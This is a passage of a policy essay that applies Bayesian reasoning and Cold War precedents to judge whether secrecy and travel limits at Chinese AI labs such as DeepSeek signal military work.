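Two American misreadings of Soviet secrecy in the 1950s were far more expensive than any of these. The Soviet Union did not disclose how many long-range bombers it had or let foreigners visit the bases or factories. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, pilots reportedly flew some of the same new M-4 bombers past the stands more than once. American analysts combined what visitors had seen there with guesses about factory capacity, and forecast that the Soviet Union would have many hundreds of heavy bombers by about 1960. Congress added roughly $900 million to the Air Force budget in 1956, largely for bombers. The Soviet Union eventually had fewer than two hundred heavy bombers.

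Photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes from July 1956 showed far fewer bombers at Soviet airfields than forecast. But after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American forecasters made the same mistake with missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, while his government kept the real numbers secret. Some American forecasters expected hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961, a secret American estimate using the first satellite photographs put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The true number seems to have been about four.

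Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed to build such a large nuclear arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Other pressures contributed to the build-up, including rivalry between the armed services and an election campaign in which John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the supposed missile gap.

The analysts were right that the Soviet government was hiding something important about its forces, but it was hiding how weak they were. If a state with too few missiles is about as likely to be secretive as one with many, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the secrecy is almost no evidence of how many it has. The same applies to an AI lab that stops describing its hardware.

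### The cases side by side

| Case | What went quiet | Who imposed it | Who noticed, and what they inferred | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research, 1940–42 | Nearly all papers on fission | Physicists, without the government | Flyorov: a secret American project | Correct by 1942, but the silence began before any large project |
| German physicists, early 1940s | Fission papers, but not the lecture lists | Scientists, after war broke out | Peierls: no crash programme | Correct; Germany had only a small project |
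| Academic cryptography, 1977–81 | Very little, despite secrecy orders | NSA and patent office | Academics: the state feared their work | Correct; most research stayed open |
| Data Encryption Standard, 1970s | Reasons for the design | IBM, after talks with the NSA | Cryptographers: a possible hidden weakness | The design resisted a secret attack, though the key was too short |
| Public-key methods at GCHQ, 1970–97 | Nothing visible | GCHQ | Nobody | GCHQ had the methods before the academics |
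| SILEX, from 2001 | Technical details of laser enrichment | US Energy Department | Critics: a danger that others would copy it | A commercial project; no known American weapons use |
| Chinese supercomputers, since about 2019 | Entries in the Top500 | Owners, perhaps on official advice | Specialists: unlisted machines, hidden because of sanctions or defence work | The machines exist; the motive is unresolved |
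| Chinese lithography, reported 2025 | The project and its staff | The state, with Huawei | Reporters, through sources: a drive for independent chipmaking | Not yet settled |
| Bomber and missile gaps, 1955–61 | Numbers of aircraft and missiles | Soviet government | American analysts: a large Soviet lead | Far fewer weapons than forecast |

### Why famous cases give too high a hit rate

This table can't show how often silence conceals military work, because the cases where it did are more likely to be remembered. People remember Flyorov because there really was an atomic bomb. If he had written to Stalin about missing papers on another subject, and the American researchers had merely changed fields, his letter would probably have been forgotten. Researchers often stop publishing because they lose a grant or take a job in industry, and historians rarely write about those cases.

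Suppose 200 research groups go quiet and 10 of them have started secret military work. The true hit rate is 5 per cent. Historians later write about 8 of those 10, because secret military projects make good stories, and about 4 of the other 190, where the mistake was expensive or amusing. A reader of their books finds 12 cases, 8 of which concealed military work, and concludes that silence is right two times out of three. In general, if a share $h$ of all silences conceal such work, and historians record a share $r_1$ of those and a share $r_0$ of the rest, then

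$$\text{recorded hit rate} = \frac{h\,r_1}{h\,r_1 + (1-h)\,r_0}.$$

In the example, $r_1$ is 0.8 and $r_0$ is about 0.02, so a silence that hid a secret is 38 times as likely to be written about as one that didn't. Readers can't correct for this, because nobody knows $r_0$ for real cases. Including some failures in the table doesn't solve the problem, since they are famous ones, selected because there was something to learn from them.

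Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often secret projects cause a silence, because projects that left a conspicuous gap are more likely to appear in accounts of scientific silence. GCHQ's work is known as a counterexample only because the agency decided to publish it.

A better estimate would start from a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every industrial laboratory whose publications fell by half within two years during the 1980s. Researchers would then find out what had happened at each one, including those with mundane explanations. Nobody seems to have done this. The period studied would need to be long past, because GCHQ kept its discovery secret for 27 years and a follow-up after ten years would have missed it.

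## How far the signs should move an estimate of military use

Without an unbiased list of past silences and what lay behind them, an analyst has to assume how often each sign accompanies military work. Bayes' rule shows what the assumptions imply. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

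$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(\text{not }A\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid\text{not }A)}$$

Here $A$ is military absorption, $E$ is the evidence, and $P(E\mid A)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the lab is doing military work.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that a prominent Chinese lab does military or intelligence work. She then learns that its engineers need approval to travel. She thinks such a rule is 90 per cent likely at an absorbed lab and 60 per cent likely at any other prominent lab, since officials restrict important people whatever they work on. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5:

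$$\frac{1}{9}\times 1.5=\frac{1}{6}$$

Odds of 1 to 6 correspond to a probability of one in seven, about 14 per cent.

Next she checks the lab's publications. She gives an absorbed lab a 40 per cent chance of continuing to publish openly, and any other lab 90 per cent. If the lab is still publishing, the ratio is 0.4/0.9 and her estimate falls to about 7 per cent. If the lab has stopped, the ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, and her estimate rises to 50 per cent.

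The jump to 50 per cent depends on her belief that labs rarely stop publishing for other reasons. But a lab may close its models to earn more money, as Alibaba did with its flagship. If commercial motives make a halt 30 per cent likely at a lab with no military work, the ratio drops to 2 and the same halt raises her estimate to only 25 per cent.

The arithmetic is easier to check with whole labs. Imagine 1,000 of them:

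| Labs | Doing military work | Not doing it | Share doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With travel approval | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| With travel approval, still publishing | 36 | 486 | 7% |
| With travel approval, publication halted | 54 | 54 | 50% |
| The same, if commercial closure makes a halt 30% likely | 54 | 162 | 25% |

An analyst who accepts the 30 per cent figure also has to use it when a lab keeps publishing. Under that figure, only 70 per cent of labs without military work would still publish, so continued publication would lower her estimate to 9 per cent instead of 7.

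For Chinese labs, the 40 per cent is the most doubtful number. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, finds that most Chinese labs publish their source code and weights, and that this has sped up the spread of Chinese AI abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. If that is right, Beijing may want a lab to keep publishing even while some of its engineers work for the army. Raising the 40 per cent to 80 changes the result from 7 per cent to 13, and continued publication is then almost no evidence either way.

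### When one policy causes several markers

The example multiplied the ratio for travel by the ratio for publication. This is correct only if, among labs of the same kind, those with travel limits are as likely to stop publishing as those without. A single government policy can easily make this untrue.

Suppose Beijing has a policy of protecting its most important labs, and it covers 90 per cent of absorbed labs and 60 per cent of the others. Every lab under the policy has three markers (travel approval for staff, travel approval for their families and screening of investors), and no other lab has any of them. Each marker then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Because the markers always appear together, seeing all three is no stronger evidence than seeing one, so the combined ratio is also 1.5. An analyst who starts at 10 per cent should therefore raise her estimate to 14 per cent. If she multiplied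 the three ratios, she would get about 3.4 and wrongly raise it to 27 per cent.

The general rule for two markers is

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid A)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid\text{not }A)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid\text{not }A,E_1)}$$

The last factor compares only labs that already have the first marker. For example, the executives whose families need approval were probably already on the travel list, so the family rule adds little to an estimate that includes the list.

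A shared cause can also make a halt in publication weaker evidence of military work. If the protection policy required labs to hold back their papers, a halt would be common even at protected labs with no military work. If a halt were 60 per cent likely whether or not a protected lab did military work, the estimate would stay at 14 per cent. By contrast, a halt would be stronger evidence than usual if Beijing were pressing its labs to release models openly and one lab stopped anyway.

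### The choice of starting probability

The same evidence leads to very different conclusions from different starting points:

| Starting probability | After travel approval | After continued publication as well | After a halt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 8% |
| 10% | 14% | 7% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% | 22% | 79% |

Two analysts could agree on what every marker means, see the same lab go silent, and still put the probability of military use at 8 and 79 per cent, because they started with different estimates of how common military work is. Further argument about travel rules wouldn't resolve that difference.

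Part of that disagreement may come from the definition of military use. The 10 per cent in the example is meaningful only if the definition specifies how much military work counts. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, to develop prototypes for uses that included warfighting. A month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to the same amount each. An analyst that autumn should have started close to 100 per cent if she was estimating the chance that a leading American lab did any military work, but close to zero if she was estimating the chance that such work occupied most of the lab's researchers.

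The Pentagon's official list of Chinese military companies can't supply the figure. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the list includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's leading AI companies. But a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, to be listed, so a lab may be missing only because it doesn't operate there. The list is also broad. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* mentions an electric carmaker and a pharmaceutical firm among the new entries.

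The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes tenders and chooses among competing suppliers, so outsiders can identify at least some of the companies it pays. Some American politicians nevertheless start out nearly certain that any Chinese company serves the military. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote in a January 2026 letter that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users makes it "impossible to distinguish between commercial and military entities" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). If this were literally true, signs such as secrecy and travel restrictions could not change an estimate of military use, because every Chinese company would already count as military.

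### Military work without silence, and silence without military work

In August 2025, two months after taking a defence contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019. Anyone who treated publication as evidence against military work would have lowered their estimate for OpenAI just after it took the contract.

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, did secret and open work side by side. After 1945 its engineers designed the Nike anti-aircraft missiles for the US Army. In 1948 the laboratory announced the transistor, and Claude Shannon published his theory of information in its journal. Shannon had also written a classified report on cryptography in 1945, and he published a version of it in 1949. A reader of the journal would have correctly seen a flourishing civilian laboratory,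 but would not have seen the secret work done there.

Analysts can just as easily mistake commercial secrecy for a sign of military use. Apple published almost no AI research until the end of 2016, when it announced that its researchers could start. It had kept quiet to protect its products. If it had been a Chinese company that restricted staff travel, foreign analysts might have found its silence sinister.

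Both mistakes appear in the table of 1,000 labs. A test based on silence misses 36 of the 90 absorbed labs with travel limits (40%) because they go on publishing. Half of the labs that fall silent have no military work, even before allowing for commercial closure.

### The evidence on DeepSeek

DeepSeek resembles the labs in the table's third row, because it reportedly limits staff travel and its publications have not clearly fallen. More direct evidence comes from a senior State Department official, who told Reuters anonymously in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so (the interview was carried by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*). The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models, so the allegation is of more than Chinese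 soldiers downloading the weights.

The official offered too little evidence for the claim. The official said DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, but Reuters could not verify the records. The official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, but the article names no institution, contract or date. The official further alleged that DeepSeek shared user data with the surveillance authorities and used shell companies to obtain American chips, but a lab could do both without working for the PLA.

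DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and neither did the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2025*, the foreign ministry's transcript of the next day's briefing, doesn't mention the company. Beijing's statements about American and allied measures have mostly been general. In China Daily's *Spokesperson* (2025), the ministry responded to South Korean restrictions that February by objecting to stretching the concept of national security too far. China's embassy in Washington made the same complaint about the Pentagon's list in 2026. Neither statement addresses what DeepSeek's engineers do. The company's silence is weak evidence of military use, since it also ignored Bloomberg's questions about travel.

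#### Tenders and downloaded models

Most of the evidence researchers have added since June 2025 comes from procurement documents. A second Reuters report, which NDTV carried in October 2025 as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, found signs of DeepSeek's models in a dozen PLA tenders from that year and of Alibaba's Qwen in only one. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools, dating from a period of about six months.

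Since the PLA can use published weights without DeepSeek's help, who wins the contracts matters most. Cheung and Lau found that private contractors had won most of them. They describe one at length, Shanxi 100 Trust, which may work on classified projects and builds its systems on Huawei chips. In their discussion, they describe no contract won by DeepSeek.

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) draws on thousands of PLA documents about AI from the previous three years. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which it evidently meant to run on its own machines. The DeepSeek model was presumably the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama, so the request is about as much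 evidence against Meta as against DeepSeek.

McFaul and Bresnick also found requests that were more alarming, including one for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. These requests show what PLA units want to do with the models, whoever builds the systems.

The threat analysis company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA's intelligence tools use models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026). Nobody concludes from this that staff at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic work for the PLA. We should expect military use of any capable model that Chinese researchers can get, so such use is weak evidence of absorption, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

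The PLA's complaints about DeepSeek's models also suggest that it was testing someone else's product. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found R1 too large for small drones and said that V3 was sometimes too aggressive in the targets it proposed. Others worried that open code might expose them to manipulation and leaks. If DeepSeek's engineers had been building the systems with them, one would expect at least some custom models, though such work might also be too secret to appear in a journal.

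#### Repetition and new information since 2025

In October 2025 a State Department spokesperson repeated the June claim almost word for word, this time on the record, but it was still one claim from one department. The military allegations in Moolenaar's January 2026 letter came from Cheung and Lau and an earlier think-tank brief, so the letter added no independent evidence. Moolenaar also acknowledged in the letter that nothing in the public record identified DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia's engineers were helping it.

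The best corroboration is a Reuters report from June 2026, in which two people said that a committee of American government departments had in 2025 approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026), which carried the report, says that the Commerce Department never published the listing, or those of more than 100 other companies, as the administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Officials from several departments, including Defense, take part in such decisions and can see intelligence that reporters can't. But Reuters did not report the committee's grounds, and the alleged chip smuggling alone could have been enough to justify the listing. The report does establish that DeepSeek's absence from the blacklist is not evidence of its innocence.

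The American ban of October 2026 adds little evidence of military use, because the same ban would make sense for a company with no military customers. National Herald's *US bars government agencies from using China's DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products because sensitive data might reach China. Beijing objected the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

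In November the two House committees published more procurement records, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. One notice, dated 10 July, specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer systems. It contained the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which McFaul and Bresnick had already quoted from a notice they dated to March 2025. Both notices may be for the same project, so a careful analyst would count them once. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

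Their more interesting finding was that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. The visits could have been sales meetings, since a military office had been seeking Zhipu's models since at least October 2024, and the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Still, repeated contact between officers and a lab's staff is better evidence about that lab than many more tenders would be. The summary mentions no such visits to DeepSeek, although the committees also wrote a classified annex.

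An estimate for DeepSeek therefore depends mainly on how far one trusts the State Department official. Starting again from the illustrative 7 per cent, the estimate rises to 13 per cent if such a claim is twice as likely when true as when false, and to 43 per cent if it is ten times as likely. The official was anonymous, spoke during a trade war and produced no document, which favours the lower ratio. The higher ratio suits someone who thinks American intelligence agencies had probably seen something specific, because the official distinguished it from open access. Either ratio moves the estimate more than the travel limits do.

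### Evidence that would discriminate better

Several kinds of evidence would be much stronger signs of military use than a travel rule. They are ranked here by how hard they would be to explain at a lab with no military work.

1. Tasking contracts. A contract in which a military or intelligence body pays the lab itself for development work would all but settle the question, whereas an ordinary software licence would not.
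2. Weapons-research secrecy qualifications. A lab has little reason to go through the official review for one unless it hopes for secret weapons work.
3. Staff moved to military institutes. Several senior engineers reappearing together at a PLA institute would be hard to explain commercially, though a single engineer may just have changed jobs.
4. Accreditation on classified networks. Approval to run a lab's models where secrets are stored shows that the state trusts the software, but a contractor may have installed published weights without the lab's help.
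5. Compute reserved for undisclosed users. A large block of chips set aside for a customer the lab won't name could serve the army, an unannounced model or a shy bank.

Finding strong evidence should move an estimate much more than failing to find it. Suppose a tasking contract becomes public at 20 per cent of absorbed labs, while a mistaken or forged document appears to show one at 0.5 per cent of other labs. An apparent contract is then 40 times as likely to be found at an absorbed lab as at another lab, so finding one would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 82 per cent. Finding none is about 0.8 times as likely at an absorbed lab, and would lower the estimate only to 8 per cent. Years of searching public records without finding a contract would not clear DeepSeek, because the most sensitive contracts are the least likely to appear there.

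CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) recommends sustained monitoring of open sources to catch early signs that the PLA is putting AI into operation. Procurement records are useful for judging a lab because they name the winning supplier. Analysts could also look for papers and patents that the lab's engineers share with authors at military institutes.

Compute is last on the list partly because outsiders would struggle to interpret it. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. Busy chips would fail to reply in time, so an auditor would learn that they were in use but not what for. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He considers clusters of that size effectively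 undetectable. A military team that needed only experiments of this kind would hardly show up in a large lab's accounts.

### Deliberate deception

A state that knows which signs foreigners watch can keep some of them looking normal with little effort. It can keep a lab's author lists complete, let the lab publish minor papers and send a well-known scientist to a conference in Singapore. The Soviet Union did something like this with biological weapons. From the 1970s Biopreparat, officially a developer of vaccines and other medicines, ran secret germ-warfare research. Western governments suspected this but began to grasp the scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

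Scher lists whistleblowers first among ways to detect covert AI projects, and suggests that offering their families asylum would encourage them. China's reported travel limits on executives' spouses and children would make such an offer much harder to accept, so outsiders are less likely to hear from a Chinese defector like Pasechnik.

Governments can also exaggerate their military capabilities. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles encouraged American belief in a missile gap, and a government that feared falling behind in AI could hint at secret military models it did not have. People who allege military use have motives too. McFaul and Bresnick published their findings in the week a House committee took up bills on chip exports, and argued for tighter limits. That doesn't make the documents false, but someone who wants a policy will tend to pick the most frightening tenders out of thousands.

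The best protection against deception is to give most weight to signs that are hard to fake or suppress. For example, a lab can easily put thirty absent engineers' names on a paper, but it would be harder to let them answer technical questions from foreign colleagues for two years while they work in a closed institute.

### Two states reading each other's precautions

In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers in Western capitals to watch for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues didn't believe in the attack but reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the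 Able Archer exercise of November 1983, some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the moment was.

The same thing could happen with AI labs, with travel lists and vetting taking the place of lit windows. Suppose Washington learns that Beijing has restricted its engineers' travel. It multiplies its odds of Chinese military use by 1.5 and vets its own labs' foreign staff more strictly. Beijing sees the vetting, suspects an American military project and extends its travel list. Washington treats the longer list as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. After four rounds, its estimate has risen from 10 per cent to 36, although no lab in either country has changed the work it does.

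The error is a case of the shared-cause problem involving two governments. Beijing extended its list in response to Washington's vetting and would have done so whether or not its labs worked for the army, so the extension should have had a likelihood ratio near 1. Before counting a rival's new precaution as evidence, an analyst should ask whether her own government provoked it. China's 2025 advice to AI founders, for example, was partly prompted by fear that Americans might arrest them.

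The two governments have few ways to reassure each other. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, which could help after an accident, but neither would believe the other if it simply denied having a secret project. Arms control treaties let each side watch the other's missiles from space and forbade interference with that monitoring. Scher points out that AI research leaves much less to observe, since its only notable physical traces are data centres and chips. A government could still make its precautions less alarming by publishing whom they cover and why, as Taiwan does with its list of protected technologies.

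How a government responds should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An estimate of 14 per cent justifies paying analysts to look for contracts and missing engineers, since this costs little and can be done without the rival noticing. A crash military programme at that estimate would probably be a response to military use that isn't happening, and the rival would have good reason to read it as mobilization.
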